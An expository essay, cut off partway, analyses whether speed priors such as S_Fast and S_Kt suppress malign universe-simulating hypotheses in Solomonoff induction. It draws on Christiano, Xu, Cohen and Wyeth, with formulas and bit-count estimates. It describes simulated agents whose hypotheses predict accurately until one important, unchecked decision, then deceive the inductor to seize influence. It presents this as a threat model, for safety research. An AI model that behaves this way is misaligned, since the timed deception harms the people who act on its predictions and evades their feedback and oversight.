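# Whether speed priors exclude universe-simulating hypotheses from universal induction

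## Universal induction and hypotheses that simulate a universe

Universal induction is a theoretical method for predicting later observations in a sequence from earlier ones. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in the 1960s. The method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts by averaging over the programs that have fitted the data so far. Nobody can carry it out, because no algorithm can determine what every program will eventually print, but theorists use it as a model of prediction with unlimited computing power.

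Some very short programs compute a whole universe. Paul Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that intelligent beings inside such a universe could work out that predictors elsewhere rely on universal induction, and could shape their universe's output to steer those predictors. Such a program would run for an enormous time before printing anything useful, but universal induction doesn't penalize it for this because it ignores runtime. A speed prior is appealing because it lowers a program's weight the longer it runs. Whether it removes the universe-simulating programs depends first on how much weight they have without it, relative to competing programs.

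### How the universal prior weighs programs

Call the predicting system the inductor, and each program it considers a hypothesis. The programs run on one fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other; this is the reference machine. A program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^−|p|, so every extra bit halves it. The universal prior, M, assigns to a string of observations x the summed weight of all programs whose output begins with x. In the notation of *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025), slightly simplified:

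M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summed over every p whose output starts with x

The weight 2^−|p| is the chance of producing p by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the inductor divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x).

Observations work by elimination. When a new bit arrives, every program that printed the other bit drops out and the survivors keep their weights. Two survivors p and q therefore stand at posterior odds of

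2^−|p| : 2^−|q|, or 2^(|q|−|p|) to 1

which are the odds they had before any data came in. Some hypotheses output probabilities instead of definite bits. For those, the inductor also multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, so a hypothesis can make up one bit of extra length by giving the data twice the probability. Chance events inside a program have a price in the same currency: a program that needs something to happen which has probability 1/1000 is in effect about 10 bits longer.

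These formulas do not include runtime. Suppose the inductor has seen 200 bits that happen to match the start of row 10^100 of a simple cellular automaton, a line of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. Program A is 130 bits long and contains the rule, a starting row and an instruction to run for 10^100 steps. Program B is 220 bits long and contains the 200 bits and an instruction to print them, followed by zeros. Program B prints the 200 bits almost immediately. At a billion steps a second, program A would need at least 10^91 seconds, while our universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The odds still favour A by 2^90 to 1, or roughly 10^27 to 1, because it is 90 bits shorter. The inductor is therefore almost certain that the next bit will be the one A outputs.

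A can be so short because 10^100 takes few bits to specify. Mark Xu (2020) points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a program that repeats an operation a vast round number of times may be shorter than one that repeats it a smaller, irregular number of times. An arbitrary 60-digit number takes about 200 bits to specify, far more than 10^100 does.

All these lengths depend on the reference machine. Neth (2022) stresses in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that different machines give different priors and predictions, though the predictions converge as data accumulate. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has a translator, so a program's lengths on the two machines differ by at most the length of a translator. That bound can still be thousands of bits, and in Christiano's argument agents can exploit the choice of machine.

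### Christiano's argument

The argument requires an inductor whose predictions matter to someone. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who feed an inductor bits from a sensor and ask it to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. A correct prediction gives them the results of that year's thinking immediately. But if the prediction comes from a hypothesis that simulates agents with other aims, they act on whatever it outputs.

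Xu lists four hypotheses that could predict such a sensor, using the case of predicting what a human will type next. A program could simulate the typist and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours. Simulating the whole universe may well take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, since the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. But the program must also specify where in the universe the typist sits, which requires a long pointer.

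A universe simulator is a hypothesis that computes a whole universe and reads its output from some place in it, called the output channel. The program that computes our own universe and reads from the right sensor, which Christiano calls the intended model, is a harmless universe simulator. A direct predictor is also harmless, since it has no goals and forecasts the observations without computing any universe. Xu's fourth kind of program is the one that causes problems.

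Some programs compute a universe with simple laws. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton whose rules fit in a few bytes and produce very intricate patterns. If such a universe is hospitable and runs for long enough, it plausibly gives rise to evolution and then to beings with goals. The literature calls these beings "consequentialists"; this report calls them simulated agents. More resources are useful for almost any goal, so the agents gain control of more of their universe over time.

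Eventually the agents in the simulated universe understand its physics completely and notice that it has a very short description. They can then infer that some short programs in a universal prior simulate their universe, and that their behaviour affects what those programs output. They cannot see which place in their universe a program reads, but they can rank the candidates by simplicity and use many of them at once. Xu suggests that agents in the Game of Life might favour cells that were alive at the start, since a rule that samples those is shorter than one that samples arbitrary cells.

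Christiano imagines the agents spending billions of years researching what to write on these channels. They simulate other universes, look for inductors whose predictions inform important decisions, and transmit copies of the observations those inductors receive. If the agents put our sensor's data on a channel, any program that reads that channel predicts our sensor correctly and survives each new observation along with the intended hypothesis. At some critical prediction, the agents send something else. Xu's example of a decision worth corrupting is which program to write and run next, where a suitable answer would recreate the agents in the inductor's own world. The true bit eliminates the hypothesis when it arrives, but by then someone may have acted on the false prediction.

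A malign hypothesis predicts accurately until a wrong prediction would serve the goals of agents it simulates. Xu argues that its program contains no instruction to switch at bit N, which would make it longer, and so less probable, than a program that simply predicts correctly. The program contains physics, a starting state and a rule for reading out cells. Agents arise when it runs, and they predict accurately and later deviate because they have reasoned that this serves their goals. Similarly, a program for our own physics contains no line about chess, although chess happens in it. The malign hypothesis does lose some probability because agents might not choose to deviate. If one civilisation in a hundred would do so, the penalty is about 7 bits.

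One difficulty is that a rule that samples a cell from the first step onward will output a lot before any agents exist to control it. Xu and Christiano reply that the channels of interest start late, after a long delay or after some pattern appears, and that a large round number takes few bits to specify. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, is less sure, and lists as one obstacle that pointers to very late times may be too complex. Both can be right, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions, though most do not. The agents would therefore have to transmit at times that are easy to specify, and they have all of history to wait for one.

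Wyeth adds that such a hypothesis must specify when the agents intervene. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the moments at which an inductor should expect interference become rarer as its history lengthens, and it slowly learns that it is not in that kind of simulation. Wyeth doesn't find this very reassuring, because it can take many years and important moments are the most at risk.

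### The anthropic update

On the argument so far, the simulated agents' hypothesis only matches the intended one in weight. Christiano thinks it gains more weight because of the anthropic update, in which the agents need to imitate only the inductors that are worth influencing and, among those, only the ones whose prior favours the agents' own universe.

Wyeth explains the gain with two invented universes, Predictoria, which contains the inductor, and Adversaria, which contains the agents. Under the universal prior, a stream of observations might come from anywhere in Predictoria, even the inside of a star, so the intended hypothesis needs extra bits to specify one particular sensor attached to one particular predictor. The agents in Adversaria copy only the observations of decision-makers, so the hypothesis that runs through Adversaria doesn't need most of those bits. By Christiano's accounting,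 it still needs the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence, which is about 10 bits if they spread their efforts evenly over a thousand targets.

The weight that universal induction gives a universe depends on the reference machine. Agents who know their own universe's physics know which machines can simulate it with a short program. They ignore inductors that use a machine on which that program is long, and concentrate on those that give their universe more weight.

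Xu guesses that roughly one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a reference machine that suits a given civilisation, and that roughly one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on a fraction f of the targets multiplies the weight on each by 1/f, an advantage of log₂(1/f) bits. The choice of prior therefore adds 20 to 30 bits, and the choice of important decisions adds another 10. The total advantage is about 30 to 40 bits, a factor of between a billion and a trillion.

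This has to be weighed against the length of the program for the agents' universe, which Xu guesses is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The low end comes from adding up the pieces for the Game of Life: about 4 to 6 bytes for the rules in the most compact known version, 8 bytes for an eight-by-eight starting pattern that might lead to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for a rule that samples a cell. The range is 80 to 8,000 bits, so the uncertainty about the universe is much larger than the whole anthropic update. Xu still thinks this length is acceptable, because the observations an inductor has in such a situation (that someone is using the universal prior, with a certain machine, for an important decision) must contain at least a megabyte of information, and any program that accounts for them must be long. That comparison is loose, as Xu partly admits, because the absolute length of the agents' universe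 matters less than whether it exceeds the length the intended hypothesis needs for its own physics and its pointer to the sensor. Wyeth reduces the question to nearly the same comparison and finds no clear answer. After reviewing the obstacles, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

In a review beneath Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the weakness to the requirement that hypotheses predict one observer's data directly. Each hypothesis therefore needs a rule that connects a universe to that observer, and malign hypotheses can specify this rule more simply. Kosoy concludes that the attack does not depend on ignoring runtime and could also affect speed priors. Demski's *malign prior arguments* lists further restatements, including one by Vlad Mikulik from 2018.

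### Whether the agents could control a channel

The most detailed challenge came from Michael Cohen (2021), in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, and Christiano answered at length in the comments. Cohen models a hypothesis as a Turing machine with work tapes, on which the simulated universe unfolds, and an output tape that the machine can only write to. Because nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, agents in the simulated universe get no evidence of what their universe is printing or which events cause the printing. Cohen supposes that they know everything about their machine except its 80 output instructions, each of which might be to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. They can do no better than spread their belief evenly over the 3^80 possibilities, which leaves them with about 127 bits of uncertainty, however intelligent they are. A conspicuous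 beacon is no more likely to affect the output tape than anything else. For every machine that prints a 1 at some point, an equally simple one prints a 0.

Christiano accepts that the agents don't know which output rule is used but denies that this matters. Infinitely many programs simulate the agents' universe with different output rules, and the agents gain weight from those whose rule they guess correctly. The intended hypothesis also needs an output rule, and a camera is very awkward to read. If physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would sit in the magnetisation of a hard drive moving across the grid, a pattern that no short rule picks out. Agents trying to make the same data easy to read could write it into successive states of one cell, repeat it in a huge number of places, or encode it in the most energetic events in their universe. In Christiano's deliberately arbitrary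 example, a fraction 2^−1000 of output rules read the camera and 2^−600 read the most energetic events, which puts the agents 400 bits ahead. The symmetry between 0 and 1 halves the weight of both sides, so it doesn't change this lead. An inverted channel also can't turn an intended 1 into a 0 at the critical moment, because it would have inverted all the earlier bits too, and the observations would already have ruled it out.

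Christiano has the better argument on this point. Cohen shows that agents must guess, and that a correct guess adds bits to their hypothesis. But the posterior odds depend on the difference between the bits each hypothesis needs, and the competing hypothesis also needs bits to specify how to read the camera, because people install cameras without considering how a Turing machine might read them.

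Cohen also doubts that agents would deliberately end their universe for one uncertain chance of influence if they believed it kept running only because its output had been correct so far. Christiano replies that nobody literally runs these programs. The scenario concerns an inductor that reasons about the universal prior in the abstract, so a false prediction shuts nothing down. Christiano acknowledges that the agents then need a reason to act on a connection that exists only because someone elsewhere is reasoning about them, and expects many people to disagree chiefly about this point.

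Later in the exchange, Cohen makes a stronger argument. If the anthropic update is so valuable, a program without agents could apply it too. The program would search through universes for data streams that matter to decision-makers and print those, with no motive to deviate. Picking out our camera among the important streams takes as many bits for this program as for the agents, so those bits cancel in the comparison. Cohen estimated the remaining bit counts, with a range for where each might settle after another hour of thought.

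| Requirement | Cohen's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| Agents guess a controllable channel correctly | 40 | 18–150 |
| Agents decide to print the important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| Agents decide to deviate | 5 | 1–12 |
| Goal-free program that applies the same update | 30 | 18–100 |

The agents' requirements total 96 bits, compared with 30 for the goal-free program. This 66-bit gap would give the agents about one part in 10^20 of the goal-free program's weight. Xu's 30 to 40 bits cannot close the gap because the goal-free program makes the same update.

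Christiano objected to the first three rows, arguing that the fair comparison is with the shortest program that scans universes for some pattern agents could deliberately produce. Such a pattern should be easier to specify than "a prediction that is important to someone". Cohen agreed that this would save many bits, and guessed that the two kinds of scan are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The two remaining rows, about what agents decide, total 20 bits, which implies that one civilisation in a million would try. Christiano called this figure surprisingly low but not indefensible. The gap therefore shrinks from 66 bits to roughly 20, give or take the difference between the scans, and its sign depends on the psychology of hypothetical civilisations and the lengths of two programs that neither of them wrote out. The exchange does not establish that malign hypotheses dominate the universal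 prior, but it makes them hard to dismiss on grounds of length alone.

### What it takes to exclude a hypothesis

Every program that fits the data has a nonzero weight under the universal prior, and also under a prior that only lowers the weights of programs with longer runtimes. Excluding a hypothesis must therefore mean making its posterior share too small to change any decision the inductor informs.

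How small that is follows from the way the inductor averages. Let s be the combined share of all malign hypotheses, m the probability they give to some event, and r the probability the remaining hypotheses give to it. The inductor reports

(1 − s)r + sm

which differs from r by s times the gap between m and r, and so by at most s. If someone will act one way when the probability is above a threshold and another way when it is below, the malign hypotheses can change the choice only if r lies within s of the threshold. In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano considers agents whose hypothesis is a thousand times as probable as the intended one and therefore holds 99.9% of the posterior; if they halve their weight they still hold 99.8%. With the odds reversed they would hold 0.1% and could shift no prediction by more than a tenth of a percentage point. For most decisions that is harmless. For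 a decision that turns on a one-in-a-million risk of disaster it is far too much, so the required share depends on the stakes.

The exclusion also has to hold when the decision is made. A malign hypothesis that starts 50 bits behind its harmless rivals catches up once it has predicted the data better than they have by a total of 50 bits. A fixed penalty can therefore exclude it early on but not later. Suppose that by the time of the decision such a hypothesis would lead its best harmless rival by 40 bits under the universal prior. To reduce its weight to a billionth of that rival's, the runtime penalty must be about 70 bits larger for the malign hypothesis than for the rival.

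## How a speed prior charges for runtime

How many bits a prior takes from a slow hypothesis depends on how it converts running time into bits. The two best-known speed priors both use a conversion that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length. If a program p takes t(p, x) steps on the reference machine to print the string x, its Kt cost is

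|p| + log₂ t(p, x)

and Kt(x), the Levin complexity of x, is the lowest Kt cost of any program that prints x. The measure is still in standard use, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) takes its definition from a 1984 paper of Levin's.

The runtime penalty is mild because it is logarithmic. Doubling the runtime adds one bit, and making it a million times as long adds 20, far less than a penalty proportional to runtime would add. Astronomical runtimes still incur a large penalty. Program A in the earlier example was 130 bits long and ran a cellular automaton for 10^100 steps. Even on the generous assumption that the reference machine needs only one step for each step of the automaton, A's runtime adds 332 bits, for a Kt total of 462. Program B was 220 bits long and stored the data directly. If it takes 1,000 steps to print them, its runtime adds 10 bits, for a Kt total of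 230. Counting runtime therefore turns A's 90-bit advantage in length into a 232-bit disadvantage overall.

### Running every program at once

The speed prior began as a schedule for running all programs. Such a schedule has to share time between programs, because if they ran one after another, the first one that never stops would block the rest. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapted a search method of Levin's into a schedule called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the length of p in bits.

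FAST runs programs in phases. Each new phase doubles the time for existing programs and adds programs one bit longer. In phase 1, the two one-bit programs get one step each. In phase 2, they get two steps each, and the four two-bit programs get one. In phase 3, the one-bit programs get four steps each, the two-bit programs two, and the eight three-bit programs one. FAST restarts every program from the beginning in each phase, but this wastes little time because each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before.

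A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps first finishes in phase 20, when its allowance reaches 2^10, or 1,024 steps. In general, a program p that needs t steps first finishes in the earliest phase i for which 2^(i−|p|) is at least t, or equivalently, i is at least |p| + log₂ t. The phase number is therefore the program's Kt cost, rounded up.

Schmidhuber calls FAST the most efficient way of computing everything. For any infinite sequence, FAST prints the first n symbols as quickly as the fastest program for that sequence, up to a factor that doesn't grow with n. Listing all strings in order of length would take on the order of n × 2^n steps to reach a string of n ones, whereas FAST takes a constant multiple of n. But the constant is roughly 2^|p| for a fast program p that has no shorter description, which is around 10^66 for a program of 220 bits.

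The prior follows from a postulate about this schedule: the total probability of all strings that FAST cannot compute within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Since each phase takes about twice as long as the last, Schmidhuber gives it half the probability. Phase i gets the factor 2^−i, and within a phase each program that prints x has its usual weight:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i × (the sum of 2^−|p| over programs that print x in phase i), summed over all phases i

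Schmidhuber also describes GUESS, a procedure that samples from this prior and makes the penalty for runtime easier to see. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a limit of 2^i steps. It then runs the reference machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of program, GUESS chooses the bit by a coin toss and halves the limit. It stops when the machine has taken more steps than the current limit allows.

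For GUESS to run a particular program p until it prints x, the coin must produce exactly the bits of p, which has probability 2^−|p|. The original budget must also be at least 2^|p| × t steps, because GUESS halves it |p| times, and a budget that large has probability of roughly 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2^(−2|p|)/t, so each bit of the program counts twice in S_Fast, once as a coin toss and once as a halving of the time budget.

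In remarks published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber supports the postulate with the everyday experience that computers produce most of their data within microseconds, while a few files take a couple of hours and very few take days. This is some reason to think that probability should fall as runtime grows, but it is weak support for the exact rate 1/t. It also concerns data that people chose to compute on machines whose time costs money.

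The postulate also applies to strings, not programs, so it makes a string improbable only if every program that prints it is slow. When a quick program can print the observed data, the postulate alone does not count against a universe simulator that prints the same data slowly. Any protection then comes from comparing the two programs' weights.

### A prior over universes

Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior to describe the distribution from which the history of our own universe comes, and he thought S_Fast the most plausible candidate. He did not design it to keep simulated universes out of an inductor's predictions. He imagines a "Great Programmer" with vast but finite resources who wants to run every computable universe, and who would sensibly choose FAST to do it. An observer inside one of these universes cannot tell which phase the schedule has reached, but later phases take more computation,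 so the observer should think it less likely that they were run. The observer therefore arrives at the speed prior, and expects to live in a universe with low Kt complexity.

Schmidhuber drew several predictions from the speed prior. Events that appear random, such as when a neutron decays, must follow from a short, fast pseudorandom generator. The probability that our universe will last 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^−n, unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. The most likely universes produce output at a steady rate, perhaps through simple processors that each interact only with their neighbours. The Game of Life, Xu's example of a universe that might contain simulated agents, has local rules like these.

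S_Fast ranks universe-computing programs by speed as well as length, and it excludes none of them. Schmidhuber considers observers who build a machine inside their universe and run FAST on it. If the first n moments of the outer universe take a number of steps proportional to n, the inner simulation is slower only by a constant factor, not exponentially slower. Simulated agents who simulate other universes, as Christiano's argument requires, therefore need not face a penalty that compounds with every level, although a constant factor can still be large.

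### The exchange rate between length and time

The definition by phases makes it awkward to compare two hypotheses. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, defined a simpler variant, S_Kt, in which a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its Kt cost. They also rewrote S_Fast in the same form:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

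Both sums run over every program p that prints x. The second formula is correct up to a constant factor. A program first finishes in phase i, where i is its Kt value rounded up, and contributes 2^−i × 2^−|p| there. It finishes again in every later phase, contributing half as much as in the phase before, so its total is twice its first contribution. Rounding up lowers the weight by less than a factor of two and the repeats double it, so the second formula is never off by more than one bit.

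Given two programs p and q that both fit the data, the odds in favour of p are

S_Kt: 2^(|q|−|p|) × t(q)/t(p)

S_Fast: 4^(|q|−|p|) × t(q)/t(p)

Under S_Kt, a program that is one bit shorter than its rival can run for twice as long and have the same weight. Under S_Fast, which is Schmidhuber's prior, it can run for four times as long. Doubling a program's runtime halves its weight under both priors, but shortening it by one bit doubles its weight under S_Kt and quadruples it under S_Fast. S_Fast therefore favors short, slow programs, such as universe simulators, more than S_Kt does.

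We can see the difference by comparing programs A and B again, along with a more closely matched pair. Program C is 100 bits long and runs for 2^50 steps, while program D is 130 bits long and runs for 2^10 steps.

| Prior | A (130 bits, 10^100 steps) against B (220 bits, 1,000 steps) | C (100 bits, 2^50 steps) against D (130 bits, 2^10 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior M | A ahead by 90 bits | C ahead by 30 bits |
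| S_Fast | B ahead by 142 bits | C ahead by 20 bits |
| S_Kt | B ahead by 232 bits | D ahead by 10 bits |

Program A is less probable than B under both speed priors because it is about 10^97 times slower. A is 90 bits shorter, but that would offset a slowdown by a factor of only 10^27 under S_Kt, or 10^54 under S_Fast. Program C is about 10^12 times slower than D. S_Fast still makes C a million times as probable as D, while S_Kt makes D a thousand times as probable as C.

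At the same rates, the 30 to 40 bits that Xu estimates malign hypotheses could gain from the anthropic update would offset a slowdown by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12 under S_Kt and 10^18 to 10^24 under S_Fast. In the earlier example, the malign hypothesis had a 40-bit lead and required a runtime penalty of 70 bits. To incur that penalty under S_Kt, it must run about 10^21 times as long as its harmless rival. Under S_Fast the lead counts as 80 bits, so the penalty must be 110 bits, which requires a slowdown by a factor of about 10^33.

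Both speed priors are computable, unlike M, and with S_Fast an inductor can sometimes leave slow programs unfinished. Filan and colleagues approximate S_Fast by running FAST for a limited number of phases, since all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^−k. Program B alone guarantees that S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^−450. The inductor therefore needs no more than about 457 phases to compute S_Fast(x) to within one per cent, and can stop before program A finishes in phase 463. Filan and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for S_Kt. Very long programs keep more of their weight under S_Kt, and the number of phases in the algorithm for S_Kt grows in proportion to 1/S_Kt(x). In the worst case, their method for S_Fast takes time exponential in the length of the data, and their method for S_Kt takes doubly exponential time.

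### What counts as a step

These comparisons depend on the reference machine, which affects runtime differently from program length. Changing the machine alters a program's length by at most the length of a translator. For time, *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) notes that a universal machine may need a number of steps proportional to t log t to imitate t steps of another machine. For a run of 10^100 steps, the penalty for time, log₂ t, is 332 bits, and this overhead adds about 8 bits plus a constant. But Filan and colleagues assume only that the overhead is polynomial. If the universal machine needed t² steps to imitate t steps, the penalty would double to 664 bits. The choice of machine could therefore raise or lower a slow hypothesis's penalty by hundreds of bits.

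The largest differences come from machines that run many computations at once. In December 2000 a correspondent on a mailing list asked about a computer that could copy itself each time it read a new program bit, with the copies running all continuations in parallel. Such a machine would compute everything much faster than FAST, and the correspondent pointed out that a speed prior based on it would satisfy the same postulate without implying that apparent randomness is pseudorandom. Schmidhuber (2000) replied that the theory assumes no machine more powerful than a general Turing machine. In his view, endless duplication leads to uncountable sets that are not needed to explain the world.

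That reply settles which machine Schmidhuber meant, but not whether the serial machine is the right one for an inductor. The choice matters a great deal for universe simulators. An automaton with a trillion cells needs at least a trillion serial steps to update every cell once, a penalty of 40 bits, whereas a machine with a processor for every cell could do the update in one step. The usual definition, which the calculations here follow, penalizes total work on a serial machine.

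### Which programs matter in the long run

The best-known theorem about speed priors is that only the fastest programs matter in the limit. Schmidhuber proved it for S_Fast, and Filan and colleagues proved it for S_Kt with an argument that also gives a bound for finite data.

Let x be an infinite sequence, and let p be a program that prints its first n symbols within f(n) steps. Let g(n) be a runtime that grows faster than f(n), so that f(n)/g(n) shrinks towards zero. Now collect all the programs q that print the same n symbols but need at least g(n) steps. Each of them has a weight of at most 2^−|q|/g(n). The factors 2^−|q| sum to at most one, so the slow programs have a combined weight of at most 1/g(n). The fast program p alone has a weight of at least 2^−|p|/f(n). The slow programs' total, divided by the weight of p, is therefore at most

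(f(n)/g(n)) × 2^|p|

As n grows, |p| stays fixed and f(n)/g(n) goes to zero, so the whole expression also goes to zero. The same reasoning applied to the S_Fast formula gives 2^(2|p|) instead of 2^|p|, with an additional factor of two.

The bound covers all slow programs together, including those nobody has thought of. B is 220 bits long and A is 10^97 times slower, so all the programs as slow as A together have at most about 10^−31 of B's weight under S_Kt. Calculated directly, A's weight alone is about 10^−70 of B's. The bound is much looser because it allows for slow programs that are almost zero bits long.

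This looseness makes the theorem useless when the fast program is long. Until the slowdown exceeds 2^|p|, the bound on the ratio is greater than one and gives no information. For program B, the threshold is about 10^66. A direct predictor that forecasts a camera's output well might need a large store of facts about the world, and could easily be a million bits long. The threshold would then be 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Below the threshold, the theorem doesn't settle whether the slow hypothesis wins, so one has to compare the lengths and runtimes of the particular programs.

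A different restriction concerns programs that are slow only at the beginning. Many universe simulators would have a large start-up cost, meaning the computation a hypothesis must do before its first useful output. Suppose a simulator spends T steps on start-up and c steps on each symbol after that, while a direct predictor spends d steps on each symbol and has no start-up cost. After n symbols, the simulator's extra charge is

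log₂((T + cn)/(dn)) bits

As n grows, this penalty falls towards log₂(c/d), which reflects the difference in the programs' ongoing computation but not the start-up computation. The theorem does not apply here because it requires the slow program's runtime to grow faster than the fast program's, and both runtimes end up proportional to n.

This happens because a speed prior penalizes a program for its total runtime so far. The direct predictor's total keeps doubling as the data accumulate, and each doubling halves its weight. The simulator's total barely changes while start-up accounts for most of it, so the simulator loses almost no further weight and the gap narrows.

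The gap narrows very slowly if the start-up takes many steps. Suppose it takes T = 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, and both programs need one step per symbol. The simulator's extra charge starts near 100 bits. It is still 80 bits after a million symbols, 60 after 10^12 and 40 after 10^18. It falls to one bit only after about 10^30 symbols, when the number of symbols equals the number of start-up steps. A sensor delivering a billion symbols a second would take about 30 years to reach the 40-bit point and some 40 trillion years to reach the one-bit point. For an inductor with a realistic amount of data, most of this charge would never disappear.

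The simulator's extra penalty shrinks sooner if the direct predictor uses many steps per symbol. At a billion steps per symbol, the predictor has run for 10^15 steps after a million symbols, and the simulator's extra penalty is then about 50 bits instead of 80. The penalty at any moment depends on the ratio between the total steps the two programs have run, so a speed prior protects an inductor better when the harmless hypothesis takes little computation.

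### Few errors in total, and one that matters

Penalising slow hypotheses could also make an inductor predict badly, if the true source of the data is slow. Filan and colleagues proved that S_Kt avoids this for a broad class of sources. Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the benchmark is an ideal predictor that already knows the distribution μ from which the data come. If μ is estimable in polynomial time, the expected loss of the S_Kt inductor over n predictions exceeds the benchmark's by at most

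2D + 2√(L × D)

where L is the benchmark's own expected loss and D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. "Estimable in polynomial time" means that some function stays within a constant factor of μ, and that a machine can compute this function exactly in a time that is a polynomial in the length of the data. When the source is deterministic and correct predictions cost nothing, L is zero and the inductor makes only logarithmically many errors. When the source is noisy, L can be as large as n, and the excess loss is at most of the order of √(n log n).

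If a hypothesis's runtime is polynomial in n, its runtime penalty is the logarithm of that polynomial, which grows in proportion to log n and so far more slowly than the data. A fixed amount of start-up computation, however large, doesn't violate this condition, because it adds only a constant to the runtime. If the observations came from a simulated universe that took a steady amount of computation to run, an S_Kt inductor would eventually learn to predict them.

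Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, also makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time, but its guarantee is weaker for random data because it doubles the weight on program length. Programs must encode the outcomes of chance events in their bits, so S_Fast in effect squares the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. For fair coin tosses, this adds one bit per toss to the bound on D, which makes the resulting limit on the loss uninformative. Filan and colleagues suspect that the result for noisy sources is false for S_Fast but leave the question open.

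These bounds seem to count against malign hypotheses, since an inductor that makes few errors has apparently not been misled often. In a review beneath Xu's essay, the researcher John Wentworth made this argument about the universal prior, which has a similar guarantee. With enough data, the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any computable world. Simulated agents who use a prediction for their own ends lose weight in the inductor's predictions when the true observation arrives, so in the long run they cannot influence anything. People could therefore give the inductor a lot of data before asking it for any output. Wentworth acknowledged that nobody can know how much is enough, because the constant in the guarantee is uncomputable.

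Christiano replied that malign behaviour requires only that some important decisions offer no feedback and that the agents can recognise those decisions. The agents can then predict honestly everywhere else. He agreed that the problem would be unimportant if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

The loss bound does not address this, because it counts errors without weighing their consequences. A wrong forecast of one pixel and a wrong answer that hands over control of a laboratory each add at most 1 to the total. For a deterministic source, the bound is about 1.4 times the Kt value of any program that prints the data. A source with a million-bit program that runs for 10^12 steps therefore permits about 1.4 million errors, and a malign hypothesis needs only one. The runtime penalty loosens the bound slightly, by about 55 errors in this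 example, because it adds 40 bits to the true program's Kt value.

The bound also assumes that the inductor receives the correct symbol after every prediction. In the earlier example, people ask an inductor what someone in a sealed room would write after a year of thought. If they act on the prediction and never put anyone in the room, the inductor never receives the correct answer. The malign hypothesis then keeps its weight, and the total that the theorem limits does not include the false prediction.

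Wentworth preferred the feedback framing to the original explanation and restated it in terms of information. In this version, people must be able to tell which answer is right in any class of problems that a malign agent could recognise, so that they can build suitable training data beforehand. Catastrophes are not central on this view, because all the training can happen before anyone relies on the system. Another reply in the thread pointed out that people must also find the relevant inputs. If they cannot find them in advance, their first encounter with such an input may be the disaster itself. Wentworth's condition is reasonable, but it is hard to meet for answers that nobody could obtain without an inductor, and those are the predictions that make an inductor most attractive.

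Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about worlds that react to the inductor. Wentworth observed that the guarantee covers only computable worlds, and that a world containing a Solomonoff inductor is not computable. He thought a better theory of such self-reference might therefore remove the problem. Christiano doubted this, because someone who merely reasons about the universal prior could be fooled in the same way in a computable world.

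S_Kt has a similar gap. Filan and colleagues consider a sequence in which each bit is the one that an approximation of S_Kt gives the lower probability. If a machine could compute the approximation in polynomial time, it could compute the sequence that quickly too, and the loss bound would allow only logarithmically many errors. But the inductor is wrong at every step, so no polynomial-time approximation exists. An environment that responds to an S_Kt inductor's predictions can therefore lie outside the sources the theorem covers, even if its own laws are quick to compute.

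A speed prior can still help with a decision that nobody will ever check, but only by reducing the malign hypothesis's share of the posterior beforehand.

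## What simulating a universe costs under a speed prior

A speed prior penalizes a universe simulator for all the computation it does before producing useful output. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives this as the reason a speed prior might help. The simulated agents must gain control of their universe, learn its fundamental laws, simulate other universes and then manipulate the prior. Faster programs may dominate the predictions long before the agents finish. Xu doesn't treat this as certain, since a universe with very fast agents could still dominate them.

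Several readers who commented on the essay thought that simulating a universe takes too many resources for the essay's argument to work. One wrote that combining execution time, memory use and program length "mostly kills this set of arguments", because simulating an entire universe requires a huge fixed amount of resources. Another objected that a computer the size of a planet would not have enough memory to read in the output of most such simulations. This reader proposed giving a program that runs for T steps a weight proportional to 2^−T, and added "Problem solved". That penalty is far harsher than a speed prior's, since a program that runs for 1,000 steps would lose 1,000 bits instead of 10. In response to the general objection, Xu said that limits on time and memory penalize every hypothesis, and doubted that they would penalize universes with agents more than others. Another reader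 asked for at least an attempt at numerical estimates.

Runtime is one quantity for which rough estimates are possible. A universe simulator that ends up under the control of agents has to pay for five kinds of work:

1. running its universe's physics until agents evolve
2. running it further while they gain control of their surroundings
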